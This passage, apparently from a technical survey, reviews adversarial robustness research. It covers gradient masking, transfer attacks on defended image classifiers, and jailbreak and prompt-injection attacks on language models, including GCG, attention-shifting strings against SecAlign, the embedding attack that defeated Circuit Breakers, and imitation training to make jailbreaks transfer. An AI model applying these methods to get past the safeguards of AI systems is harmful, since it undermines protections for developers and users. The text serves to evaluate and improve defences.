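Masking can also be measured more directly by the approximation ratio $S_h / M_h$, which is the loss the single-step attack reaches divided by the highest possible loss. Tramèr and colleagues estimated this ratio on 1,000 test images. They substituted the loss from an iterative attack for $M_h$, which nobody can compute exactly, so the true ratios may be lower.

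For Inception v3, the ratio was 19% without a defence and 7% after training on the classifier's own attacks. It was 13% after training with two fixed source models and 18% with three. Inception ResNet v2 followed the same pattern, with 17% undefended, 8% after training on its own attacks and 14% with two fixed source models.

Tramèr and colleagues' wording is ambiguous. They describe the attack as getting "within 19%" of the optimum, which would normally mean reaching 81% of it, but they treat the fall to 7% as a sign that the attack had become less effective. That only makes sense if a higher figure means less masking.

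The recovery fits the decoupling argument well. As the share of training attacks computed on the classifier itself fell from 100% to a third and then to a quarter, the ratio rose each time. After training with fixed sources, two gradient steps also did more damage than a random step followed by one gradient step, as they do on an undefended classifier.

### Tests for masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspect masking:

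- Single-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack should do better with the same access, unless it gets stuck.
- Attacks made without the target's weights succeed more often than attacks made with them. An attacker who has the weights could always ignore them.
- An attack with no limit on the size of its changes succeeds less than 100% of the time. Such an attacker could replace the whole image.
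- Random sampling finds successful attacks where gradient-guided search does not.
- A much larger limit on the changes does not produce a much higher success rate.

Kurakin and colleagues' classifier fails the second test because attacks computed on Inception v4 fooled it more often than attacks computed on the classifier itself. Passing all five tests does not prove that a model's gradients are sound, because the list may not cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge.

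"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference that claimed, or appeared to offer, robustness against attackers who have the model's weights. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

One of the seven defences converted each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, a step with no usable gradient. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under its designers' attack but only 67% under attacks transferred from another model. Athalye and colleagues replaced the conversion with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the conversion had made the classifier weaker. They explain that the classifier had trained against a weak attack, so it had never learned to resist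 a strong one.

### Borrowing attacks from a defended model

The two defences without masked gradients both used adversarial training, and one included attacks from another model. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found that iterative attacks transfer well between classifiers trained in the same way. Attacks from one undefended classifier reduced another's accuracy to 2.7%, but reduced an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy only to 55.8%. Attacks from a second adversarially trained classifier reduced the first one's accuracy to 28.5%.

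They therefore took their training attacks from a classifier that already had a defence. Cascade adversarial training works as follows:

1. Train a first classifier with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Run an iterative attack on this classifier for all the training images, and store the results.
3. Train a second classifier from scratch on clean images, the stored attacks and single-step attacks computed on the second classifier itself.

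Na and colleagues also tested an extra loss term that penalises a classifier for internally representing an attacked image differently from the clean one. The table shows the accuracy of 110-layer classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, when the attacker had the weights and could shift pixels by up to 4 out of 255. The stronger attack, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Na and colleagues ran it on only 100 images.

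| Training | Basic iterative attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Own single-step attacks | 9.2% | 4% |
| Plus attacks from undefended models (ensemble) | 21.1% | 6% |
| Plus attacks from a defended model (cascade) | 33.4% | 5% |
| Ensemble, with the extra loss | 38.3% | 16% |
| Cascade, with the extra loss | 42.5% | 15% |

Training on attacks from a defended model more than tripled the classifier's accuracy under the basic iterative attack. Under the stronger attack, it classified one more image in 100 correctly, which could easily be chance. The extra loss made a larger difference, but the classifiers still misclassified about 85% of the images.

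Athalye and colleagues could not reduce these results further because Na and colleagues had already used a strong attack. They quote 16% accuracy for cascade training in their text and 15% in their table. The 15% matches the cascade result above, while the 16% matches ensemble adversarial training with the extra loss. At about the same limit, adversarial training on iterative attacks recomputed throughout training kept accuracy above 70%. So cascade training gave little robustness even though it was judged free of masking.

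### Weak search in text

Language models can seem more robust than they are even without gradient masking, because searching for attacks on text is difficult. In the first experiments on chat models, search algorithms rarely found a prompt that produced harmful text. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) points out that the models might have been robust or the algorithms too weak, and describes a way to tell. The tester first tries every prompt in a small set until one makes the model produce a certain rare continuation, then runs the attack algorithm on the same set. Since the set is known to contain a solution, an algorithm that finds none is too weak.

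*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets et al., 2025) examined GCG, the standard gradient-guided token search, in the setting other researchers had used to test SecAlign. SecAlign defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the model processes, such as a web page. GCG had succeeded against SecAlign almost 0% of the time.

At each step, GCG uses the gradient to choose 512 single-token swaps, tests them all on the model and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Pandya and colleagues compared this with a version that chooses the swaps at random. Both versions started from the same string of 20 tokens and ran for 500 steps, on 50 examples with up to five runs each. On average, using the gradient made almost no difference to the lowest loss reached.

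The researchers then searched instead for strings that shift the model's attention, the weights it gives earlier tokens when predicting the next one, onto the hidden instruction. This attack succeeded 75% of the time against a Mistral model trained with SecAlign and 57% against a Llama 3 model. It used up to 25 added tokens, slightly more than the 20 in the original tests, but the near-zero result had clearly overstated the defence. The comparison does not show whether SecAlign's training had made the gradients less informative. They may have been just as uninformative before it, but in either case the low attack success rate makes the model look more robust than it is.

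Training can also make the search harder without removing the attacks. In the "purple" experiment, Kim and colleagues spent an average of 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to find each string, and against the trained models they sometimes had to start the search from a string written by hand. Athalye and colleagues argue that this extra effort should not count as robustness. They consider two defences equally robust even if an attack takes one second on one and ten seconds on the other. The extra effort may still deter some attackers, but only until someone shares a working jailbreak.

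### Circuit Breakers

The most instructive case for jailbreaks is a defence called Circuit Breakers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted to avoid teaching a model to resist particular attacks. Whatever the prompt, they reasoned, a model that writes a harmful answer must pass through internal states associated with harmful content. Their method changes those states, with a training loss of

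$$c_s \max\big(0, \cos(r(x_s), r_0(x_s))\big) + c_r \,\| r(x_r) - r_0(x_r) \|_2$$

- $x_s$ is a harmful text, and $x_r$ is an ordinary one.
- $r_0$ gives the internal states of the original model, which stays frozen, and $r$ gives those of the model in training.
- $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
- $c_s$ and $c_r$ are weights. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with the two equal.

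The first term pushes the model's states on harmful text until they are at right angles to their original direction. The second keeps its states on ordinary text where they were. Training took 150 steps and 20 minutes on one processor. Under attack, the resulting model often begins a harmful answer and then produces meaningless text.

Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, with nine kinds of attack and with no attack. The average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3. The tests included an embedding attack. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before processing it. An attacker who runs the model can adjust these numbers directly and smoothly, as in an attack on an image, instead of choosing among tokens. This attack succeeded on 15.7% of requests with the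 defended Mistral model and 9.6% with the defended Llama 3.

Such low figures should have raised suspicion, because the attack could move the embeddings any distance. According to the third of Athalye and colleagues' tests, it should have succeeded 100% of the time. Even against the original Llama 3, without the defence, it succeeded only 80.4% of the time.

A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the embedding attack with three changes. They replaced the optimiser, whose results had depended heavily on its step size, with one that uses only the sign of the gradient. They started the search from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of identical letters. These two changes raised the success rate to 57.2% for Mistral and 51.7% for Llama 3. They then generated 20 answers to each request during the attack and counted the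 attack as successful if any answer was harmful, which raised both rates to 100%.

The same attack had a 100% success rate on three models without circuit breakers, so it cannot show whether the defence helps against weaker attackers. Users of a commercial chat service could not run this attack, because they cannot change embeddings. Schwinn and Geisler recommend it as a sanity check and say that if an unlimited attack fails, the tester should suspect the attack is faulty before trusting the defence.

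Attacks made of ordinary tokens improved as well. GCG normally looks for a string that makes the model open its answer with an agreeable phrase, which is a poor aim against a model that can start a harmful answer and then break down. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) instead scores the answers the model actually gives. This raised GCG's success rate against the defended Llama 3 from 2% to 23%, and the rate reached 50% on a subset of the requests. However, the defended model's answers often began to stutter towards the end.

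The attack by Nasr and colleagues does not use the target's gradients. Instead, a second language model writes a prompt, receives the target's answer and a score, and uses them to write the next prompt, for five rounds. The score combines a safety classifier's rating with the probability the target assigns to a harmful answer. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 such sessions for each request and used reinforcement learning to update the attacking model. The attack succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests. We cannot compare this rate directly with the earlier figures for single attempts, because it covers at least 160 prompts per request, but it shows that successful prompts in ordinary language existed all along.

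Nasr and colleagues group Circuit Breakers with defences that train on existing attacks, and see its failure as evidence that such training does not generalise. In the original paper, however, Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety training write harmful requests and answers, and trained on those texts without optimising them to break a model.

They came closest to training on an attack with Llama 3, when they removed the harmful requests from its training data and kept only the answers, so that the model would process harmful text without refusing first. This resembles an attack that writes the start of the model's answer for it, and it reduced the average attack success rate over six tests from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also used a fixed set of known attacks to choose the training settings, but did not train the model on those attacks. The defence's failure is therefore strong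 evidence that early tests of a defence can be badly wrong, but only weak evidence about training on attacks from other models.

### What fixed attacks do to the incentive

The second premise of the argument for refusals, decoupling, holds in a narrow sense. When the training attacks come from fixed models, widening the gap between $S_h$ and $M_h$ no longer lowers the training loss. Similarly, when a language model trains on a list of collected jailbreaks, interfering with the search for new ones doesn't lower the loss. The loss falls only if refusals become more probable on the listed prompts.

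Removing the reward for a wide gap between $S_h$ and $M_h$ does not make $M_h$ small, since an undefended model has no incentive to mask its gradients either. When Inception v3 was trained with three fixed source models, its approximation ratio returned to 18%, close to the undefended classifier's 19%, but iterative attacks by someone with the weights still defeated it. Training on attacks from other models reduces $M_h$ only if those attacks are close to the worst attacks on the target, or if resistance to them carries over to the worst ones. In cascade training, neither happened to any useful degree.

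Training on fixed attacks doesn't guarantee that a model's gradients will be useful for finding new attacks either, because the loss doesn't reward useful gradients. A developer could train on old jailbreaks, test the model with GCG, and measure almost no successes because the gradients guide GCG's search poorly. To rule this out, the developer would have to show that the same search finds attacks where they are known to exist, and also try attacks that don't depend on gradients.

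## What an unseen attacker can mean

An attacker can be new to a model in several ways, and a defence that copes with one may fail against another. We can write a transferred attack on an image as

$$x^{\text{adv}} = A(S, x, y),$$

where $A$ is the attack algorithm, $S$ is the source model, $x$ is the image and $y$ is its correct label. An attacker can differ from the training attacks in four ways:

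1. **New source model.** The attacker runs a familiar algorithm on a different $S$.
2. **New algorithm.** The attacker uses a different $A$ that is about as strong as the old one.
3. **Stronger search.** The attacker improves $A$, or spends more computation on it, and so gets closer to the most damaging image that the limit on pixel changes allows.
4. **Feedback from the target.** The attacker uses the target model's weights or answers, so the attack also depends on the target.

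A stronger search is usually also a new algorithm, so the second and third kinds overlap. In practice, they differ in how much damage the algorithm does to models in general. The guarantee for ensemble adversarial training covers new sources and algorithms, but not an attacker "much stronger" than those in training.

Tramèr and colleagues tested only the first two kinds on ImageNet, and their best model did well. Other researchers then attacked the released models with better search methods.

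### How the released models fell

Iterative attacks rarely transferred to other models, so they had seemed harmless to anyone who kept their weights secret. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attributed the poor transfer to overfitting, in which the attack ends at an image that fools the source model but few others. In their tests, an ordinary iterative attack became less successful on other models as it took more steps.

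Their attack, which won both attack tracks of the NIPS 2017 competition, keeps a running total of past gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(h(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(h(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

- $h$ is the source model, and $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps.
- $g_t$ is the running total, which starts at zero.
- $\mu$ sets how much of the old total to keep. The researchers used 1, which keeps all of it.
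- $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Dividing by it puts the gradients from different steps on the same scale.
- $\alpha$ is the size of each step.

Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 over three steps. An ordinary iterative attack raises the pixel's value, lowers it, then raises it again. The momentum attack uses the running totals, which are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, so it raises the value at every step.

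With a single undefended source model, the momentum attack still fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 at most 15.7% of the time. The researchers therefore attacked several source models at once by averaging their class scores. For each of the three released models, they used the other six classifiers in their study as sources, including two that were ensemble-trained. Success rates rose to between 23% and 40%.

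They reached about 60% only under a looser limit, which restricts the overall size of the change instead of the shift in each pixel, so some pixels can shift by more than 16 if others shift less.

In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) did much better with only four ordinary classifiers as sources. They noticed that defended classifiers rely on different parts of an image than ordinary ones do, so an attack fitted closely to an ordinary classifier changes the wrong parts. Their attack has to work on many copies of the image, each shifted by a few pixels, which makes it depend less on exact positions. A slightly shifted image has almost the same gradient, so the attacker calculates only one gradient per step and then blurs it.

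This attack, combined with momentum and random resizing, succeeded an average of 82% of the time against eight defences, including the three released models and the top three defences from the NIPS competition.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, also used four ordinary classifiers. Their baseline, which adds darkened copies of the image to the earlier techniques, fooled the released models 87% to 91% of the time. Their own attack, which first takes five exploratory steps of ten times the normal size to build up momentum, succeeded at least 95% of the time.

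An attacker can also use more source models. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the 2017 momentum attack on twenty ordinary classifiers at once.

The table gives success rates in percent against the three released models. All the attacks except the one marked "looser limit" could change each pixel by up to 16 out of 255, almost the same limit that Tramèr and colleagues used.

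| Study | Attack | Source models | Inception v3, two fixed sources | Inception v3, three fixed sources | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dong and colleagues (2017) | Momentum | Six, two of them ensemble-trained | 37.6 | 40.3 | 23.3 |
| Dong and colleagues (2017) | Momentum, looser limit | The same six | 59.8 | 66.5 | 56.4 |
| Dong and colleagues (2019) | Momentum | Four ordinary | 50.5 | 48.3 | 32.8 |
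| Dong and colleagues (2019) | Shifts, resizing and momentum | Four ordinary | 84.8 | 82.7 | 78.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Baseline | Four ordinary | 91.3 | 90.1 | 86.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Baseline with exploratory steps | Four ordinary | 98.0 | 97.2 | 95.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Momentum | Four ordinary | – | 78.3 | 69.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | Momentum | Twenty ordinary | – | 97.2 | 95.2 |

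These attacks succeeded because they used better search methods, not because their source models were new. The four source models used in 2019 and in 2022 included both designs that had supplied fixed training attacks for the Inception ResNet v2. The attackers neither queried the target nor used its weights.

Tramèr and colleagues found that, with the algorithms of the time, attacking their three held-out models jointly was no more effective than attacking them one at a time. But with momentum, going from four source models to twenty raised the success rate against Inception ResNet v2 by 26 percentage points. Yang and colleagues got most of that gain with a fifth of the computation by choosing four of the twenty models at random for each step. This version fooled Inception ResNet v2 89.6% of the time and took about six minutes to prepare 1,000 images.

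### Defended models as sources

Wang and colleagues' attacks fooled two other adversarially trained classifiers, a ResNet-101 and a Swin-B, only 21% to 31% of the time. But their four source models had no defences, and an attacker could choose better ones.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks against a large collection of public classifiers, some defended and some not. Attackers did best when their source model and the target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack from undefended sources lowered the accuracy of defended targets by 4.6 points on average, while the strongest from a defended source lowered it by 17.2 points. Against undefended targets, undefended sources did far more damage.

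The defended source model's robustness made little difference. Most benchmarks test a defence only with attacks from undefended models, so they can badly understate the risk from a new source.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) compares 36 classifiers and reports that attacks generated on adversarially trained ones transfer better than attacks generated on ordinary ones. A developer who publishes a robust model may thus help attackers create better attacks on other developers' models.

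### PubDef's attacker

A developer can respond by including defended models among the training sources. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, did so, after first setting out what their attacker can do:

- The attacker can download any public classifier for the same task and use its weights.
- The attacker cannot train or fine-tune a classifier.
- The attacker can submit attacked images to the target, but cannot use many queries to improve them.

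The target's weights and training data are secret. The researchers chose these limits because a company can restrict many other attacks by other means, such as keeping its weights private, limiting the number of queries and watching for suspicious ones. Attacks from public models require few resources and get past all of these measures.

So the attacker chooses a source model and an algorithm. With $s$ public models and $a$ known algorithms, there are $s \cdot a$ possible attacks. The researchers treat the contest as a game in which the attacker picks one of these attacks, the defender picks a classifier, and the defender's payoff is the classifier's accuracy under that attack.

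In a simple version, the defender trains a separate classifier against each attack and chooses among the classifiers, possibly at random. In results for one algorithm and four source models, each classifier did well against its own attack but worse against some of the others. If both sides play as well as they can, the expected accuracy is 73.0%.

The defender can do better by training one classifier on all the attacks:

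$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{s\cdot a} \pi_i\, L\big(f_\theta(x^{\text{adv}}_i), y\big)\Big]$$

- $f_\theta$ is the classifier in training, with weights $\theta$.
- $x^{\text{adv}}_i$ is the image under attack number $i$.
- $\pi_i$ is the weight on that attack, which stands for the chance that the attacker chooses it.

The first term keeps the classifier accurate on clean images, and the second makes it accurate under attack. With equal weights on the four attacks, a single classifier scored between 90.4% and 96.3%, depending on the attack. This may not be the best strategy, because nobody has an efficient way to solve this version of the game. Choosing one attack at random for each training step did about as well in most cases as putting more weight on whichever attacks were working best at the time.

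None of the attacks $x^{\text{adv}}_i$ depends on $\theta$, so PubDef trains only on a fixed attack set, without the in-loop attacks that Tramèr and colleagues had kept. Preparing the attacks in advance also saves time. The researchers estimate that creating them and training for 50 passes through the data takes about half as long as ordinary adversarial training.

### Choosing the source models

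Training on every public model would be expensive, so Sitawarin and colleagues looked for a small, varied set. They found that a source model's training method mattered more than its design, and sorted the public models into four groups:

- ordinary training
- adversarial training with a limit on the shift in each pixel
- adversarial training with a limit on the overall size of the change
- training for robustness to image corruption

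They started with one model from each group, choosing the most robust one if the group had a robustness ranking. They then tested the resulting classifier against attacks from all the public models. If another model's attacks exposed a weakness, they swapped that model in for the one from its group. For ImageNet they used three groups, because they found no suitable public models with a limit on the overall change.

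Sitawarin and colleagues tested each classifier with 24 public source models and 11 algorithms, for a total of 264 attacks. Only three or four of these attacks had appeared in training, all made with the same basic iterative algorithm. Some of the other algorithms used momentum, shifted images or both, so the test covered the techniques that had broken the earlier models.

On ImageNet, PubDef's accuracy was 70.6% under the worst attack seen in training and 63.0% under the worst unseen one. The drop was smaller on CIFAR-10, from 90.3% to 88.6%. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images was 78.6%, only 1.8 points below that of an undefended classifier.

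These are good results for new sources and new algorithms, but the choice of training sources depended partly on the public models used for testing. One training source was swapped on ImageNet as a result and none on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 result is cleaner.

### What happens when a group is missing

The researchers also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with one group left out. The table shows accuracy under the worst of all the attacks.

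| Groups used in training | Accuracy under the worst attack | Change |
|---|---:|---:|
| All four | 88.6% | – |
| Without ordinary training | 83.4% | −5.2 |
| Without the per-pixel limit | 80.6% | −8.0 |
| Without the overall limit | 60.1% | −28.5 |
| Without corruption training | 56.9% | −31.7 |

In every case, the worst attack came from the missing group. Training on three sources instead of four might explain some of the loss, so the researchers also replaced the missing model with a second one from another group. The pattern remained, but the loss from omitting corruption training became much smaller.

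Adding models from groups already represented, to go from four sources to 8, 12 or 24, raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about one. Choosing four sources entirely at random gave 62.9% on average, well below the selected set's 88.6% and worse than the best ordinary adversarial training.

Robustness carried over between groups, but mostly in one direction. A classifier trained on attacks from a single model with the overall limit was over 80% accurate against attacks from the per-pixel group. Training on attacks from a per-pixel model gave little protection against the overall-limit group. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred attacks occupy a small region of the possible changes to an image, so a few well-chosen examples can cover most of it. In the two groups of adversarially trained models, the changes made by different attacks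 did point in fairly similar directions.

The experiment with missing groups suggests what might happen if somebody published a model trained in a fifth way. The developer might lose a few points or about thirty, and could not know which before seeing attacks from the new model.

### Feedback from the target

PubDef offers no protection to a classifier whose weights become known. An iterative attack on the target itself reduced its accuracy to 0%.

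An attacker can also learn from the target's answers. Tramèr and colleagues described one way to do this but did not test it. If the target returns its confidence in each class, an attacker can estimate the gradient by making tiny changes to an image and measuring how the scores change. Sitawarin and colleagues tested a simpler method, the Square attack, which tries random changes and uses the scores to guide the search. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Ordinary adversarial training" refers to the best public classifier of the same design trained on in-loop attacks.

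| Data and training | Clean images | Worst transferred attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 96.3 | 0.0 | 36.6 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 | 77.9 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-10, PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 55.2 | 8.8 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 80.4 | 0.0 | 49.9 | 17.9 |
| ImageNet, ordinary adversarial training | 63.0 | 36.2 | 58.4 | 57.6 |
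| ImageNet, PubDef | 78.6 | 63.0 | 55.1 | 32.3 |

On CIFAR-10, PubDef does 20 points better than ordinary adversarial training against transferred attacks but 58 points worse against an attacker with 1,000 queries. Ordinary adversarial training is therefore the better of the two for a service that returns scores and allows many queries, though the first comparison alone would suggest the opposite.

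The 27-point lead over ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet may overstate PubDef's advantage. The list of source models includes a ResNet-50 that appears to be the comparison classifier. If so, that classifier's 36.2% comes from an attack on its own weights. The CIFAR-10 comparison does not have this problem.

A separate defence against queries can fill part of the gap. Adding random noise to each image before classification raised PubDef's CIFAR-10 accuracy after 1,000 attack queries from 8.8% to 79.8%, but lowered its clean accuracy to 88.9%. Most of this protection came from the noise rather than PubDef, since noise also raised the undefended classifier's accuracy from 0.2% to 66.2%.

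### Two ways to limit the attacker

Both defences depend on limits to what attackers can do. Ensemble adversarial training assumed that future attackers would not be much stronger, which soon proved false. PubDef's limits are more practical because a company can enforce some of them by keeping its weights secret and restricting queries. But it cannot stop a determined attacker from training a private source model, perhaps using the target's answers as labels. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they tested only small changes to each pixel.

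However, PubDef's limits on an attacker's access would not have ruled out the attacks that broke the ensemble-trained models. Those attackers used public classifiers, trained nothing and sent no queries to the target. PubDef's game also assumes a fixed list of known algorithms, but a better algorithm can appear at any time.

PubDef trained on only one of the 11 algorithms it was tested against, so its results are a reason to expect more resilience than Tramèr and colleagues' models had. But its tests of stronger search were limited. The researchers attacked groups of four public models jointly and found that this did less damage than the best attack from a single model. Tramèr and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2017, before better algorithms made joint attacks so effective.

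### The same four attackers for language models

The first kind of attacker takes a jailbreak from a source model that the developer did not use in training. In the prompt injection tests in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), success depended heavily on the kind of source model, as with image classifiers. Attack strings optimised on a version of Llama 3 with the SecAlign defence worked 63.9% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a related model with a similar defence. Strings from Mistral and Qwen models never worked.

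A new attack algorithm can be a much bigger change for text than for images, because there is no agreed limit on how a jailbreak may alter a request. A developer who trains on optimised strings could face an attacker who only rewords requests. In tests by Latif and colleagues, rewording alone made one small model comply with most requests.

In the prompt injection study, strings found by GCG, the standard token search, did not transfer to Meta-SecAlign-8B at all, even after 5,000 steps. The strings that worked 63.9% of the time came from a stronger version of GCG that also uses saved copies of the source model from different stages of its defensive training. A developer who tested only with ordinary GCG would have missed this weakness.

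Finally, an attacker can use feedback from the target. Five more steps of the stronger search, run on Meta-SecAlign-8B itself with ten examples, produced a string that worked on 78.3% of 198 new examples. That search requires the target's weights, but users of a chat service also get feedback, because they can read each refusal and try again. PubDef's ban on learning from queries suits a system such as a login check, where one failed attack may expose the attacker. The ban is much harder to enforce for an assistant that people use by sending repeated messages.

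## Whether jailbreaks transfer between language models

A jailbreak found on a source model is a useful training example only if it would also work on the target. The belief that many jailbreaks transfer comes largely from the 2023 paper that introduced GCG. It reported strings that were universal (one string worked on many different requests) and transferable. The researchers optimised them on one to four open models, all versions of Vicuna or Guanaco, and then used them against other models, including the commercial GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

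### Optimised strings on 13 open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy tested this claim on 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025). They used the same three sets of source models to optimise 20-token strings on 25 harmful requests, allowing up to 24 hours for each search. They measured how many percentage points each string added to the share of harmful answers.

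The strings worked on some models, such as Koala-7B. But the average increase was close to zero on all six models whose developers had used preference training or reinforcement learning for safety (two versions each of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling). Two other automatic attacks produced the same pattern.

Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original settings and got similar success rates on the same open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. So the 2023 results were real, but they came from models that happened to be easy to jailbreak.

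When the researchers then optimised strings on the six resistant models, the strings still did not transfer reliably, even between the smaller and larger versions of Llama 2. However, many of them barely worked on the model they were optimised on. Strings optimised on the larger Llama 2 added only 4 points on average on that same model. The experiment therefore shows that GCG rarely finds transferable jailbreaks for these models, though such jailbreaks may still exist, as Meade and colleagues also note.

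### Is preference training the reason?

Models that had learned to refuse only through supervised fine-tuning were much easier to jailbreak. Several of them refused plain harmful requests almost as often as the resistant models. But after 100 search steps, the strings added at least 40 points on the fine-tuned models and nothing on the smaller Llama 2 or on Starling. One fine-tuned model, trained to imitate Llama 2's answers, learned to refuse harmful requests but was still vulnerable to the strings.

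This is limited evidence that attack strings from other models are good training data for fine-tuned models and nearly useless for preference-trained ones, because the models differed in many other ways and people had tested several of the resistant ones extensively for weaknesses before release. Preference training gave no advantage in the one pair of models that Meade and colleagues trained from the same base model and safety dataset. They suspect that the model, with 1.3 billion parameters, was too small or had too little data.

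Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, found the opposite order in Tülu 3, an open model with a public version for each stage of training. Ten steps of GCG run directly on each version succeeded on 31% of requests after supervised fine-tuning, 52% after preference training and 54% after the final reinforcement learning stage. Preference training therefore doesn't reliably indicate that a model will resist attack strings borrowed from other models, so a developer has to test the target model.

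### Strength and similarity

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied a fixed set of jailbreaks instead of optimising new ones. They applied 33 methods to 313 harmful requests and gave the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt ten times. The strength of a jailbreak on the source model $S$ is its average score:

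$$\mu_S(\tilde{x}) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} J(x, r_j)$$

- $x$ is the original request, and $\tilde{x}$ is the jailbreak built from it.
- $r_j$ is the source model's answer number $j$ to $\tilde{x}$.
- $J$ is a judge's score, from 0 for a refusal or a useless answer to 1 for a fully harmful and helpful one.

The jailbreak counts as a success on the target if the best of the target's ten answers scores at least 0.5.

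To measure how similar two models are, the researchers gave both of them 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded their internal states about four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt in each model, they listed its 100 nearest neighbours, the other prompts with the closest states. The similarity is the number of neighbours that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If two models share 44 of 100 neighbours on average, their similarity is 44/(100 + 100 − 44), or about 0.28.

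Finally, the researchers checked how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. They measured the chance that a random prompt that works on the target is stronger on the source than a random prompt that fails on the target. A score of 0.5 would mean that strength on the source does not predict success.

The chance that a jailbreak transferred between two models rose with their similarity. It was never low for very similar models, but it was also high for some dissimilar pairs. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

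Angell and colleagues then made source models more similar to their targets. They trained each source to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the source's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. They never sent the target a harmful request. When Qwen 2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours to 59.

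Angell and colleagues trained source models to imitate a target model's answers to harmless queries. In all three pairs of models they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the source then worked better on the target, as did GCG strings optimised on the imitating model. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit representations that models share, rather than quirks of individual models. Imitation also changes the style and content of the source's answers, so shared representations may not be the whole explanation. Either way, an attacker can use harmless queries to make a source model better for developing jailbreaks that transfer, and these queries give the target's developer little reason for suspicion.

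### Pushing away from refusal

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for the property that makes an adversarial suffix work on requests other than the one it was made for. They ran GCG on four open models, creating 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests.

For each model, they also calculated a refusal direction, which is the average internal state on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to a model's states makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones. A string's "push" is how far it moves a prompt's state backwards along this direction.

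Strings with a larger push worked on more requests. An increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success on a new request by about 3.6 for Llama 3.2 and about 35 for Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained at most 5% of the variation.

The researchers then changed GCG to favour a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the share of successful combinations of string and request rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, a clear relative gain, but the improved strings were still far from universal.

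Most of this analysis concerns new requests to the same model. Between models, jailbreak strings developed on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than the reverse. Llama 3.2 was harder to break, so a string that succeeded there may have been stronger than Qwen 2.5 required. If a developer's target model is harder to break than the available source models, strings from those models may be too weak to be useful.

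### Why text can transfer when internal changes do not

Some attacks change a model's internal states directly, as the embedding attack on Circuit Breakers did. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why these attacks usually fail on other models. They consider two networks that always give the same output but store information differently:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x), \qquad \tilde{f}(x) = (Q^{T}w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big) = f(x)$$

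- $\phi(x)$ is the first network's internal state for the input $x$, a list of $H$ numbers.
- $w$ is the list of weights that turns this state into an output.
- $Q$ is an invertible matrix that rearranges the internal state for the second network.

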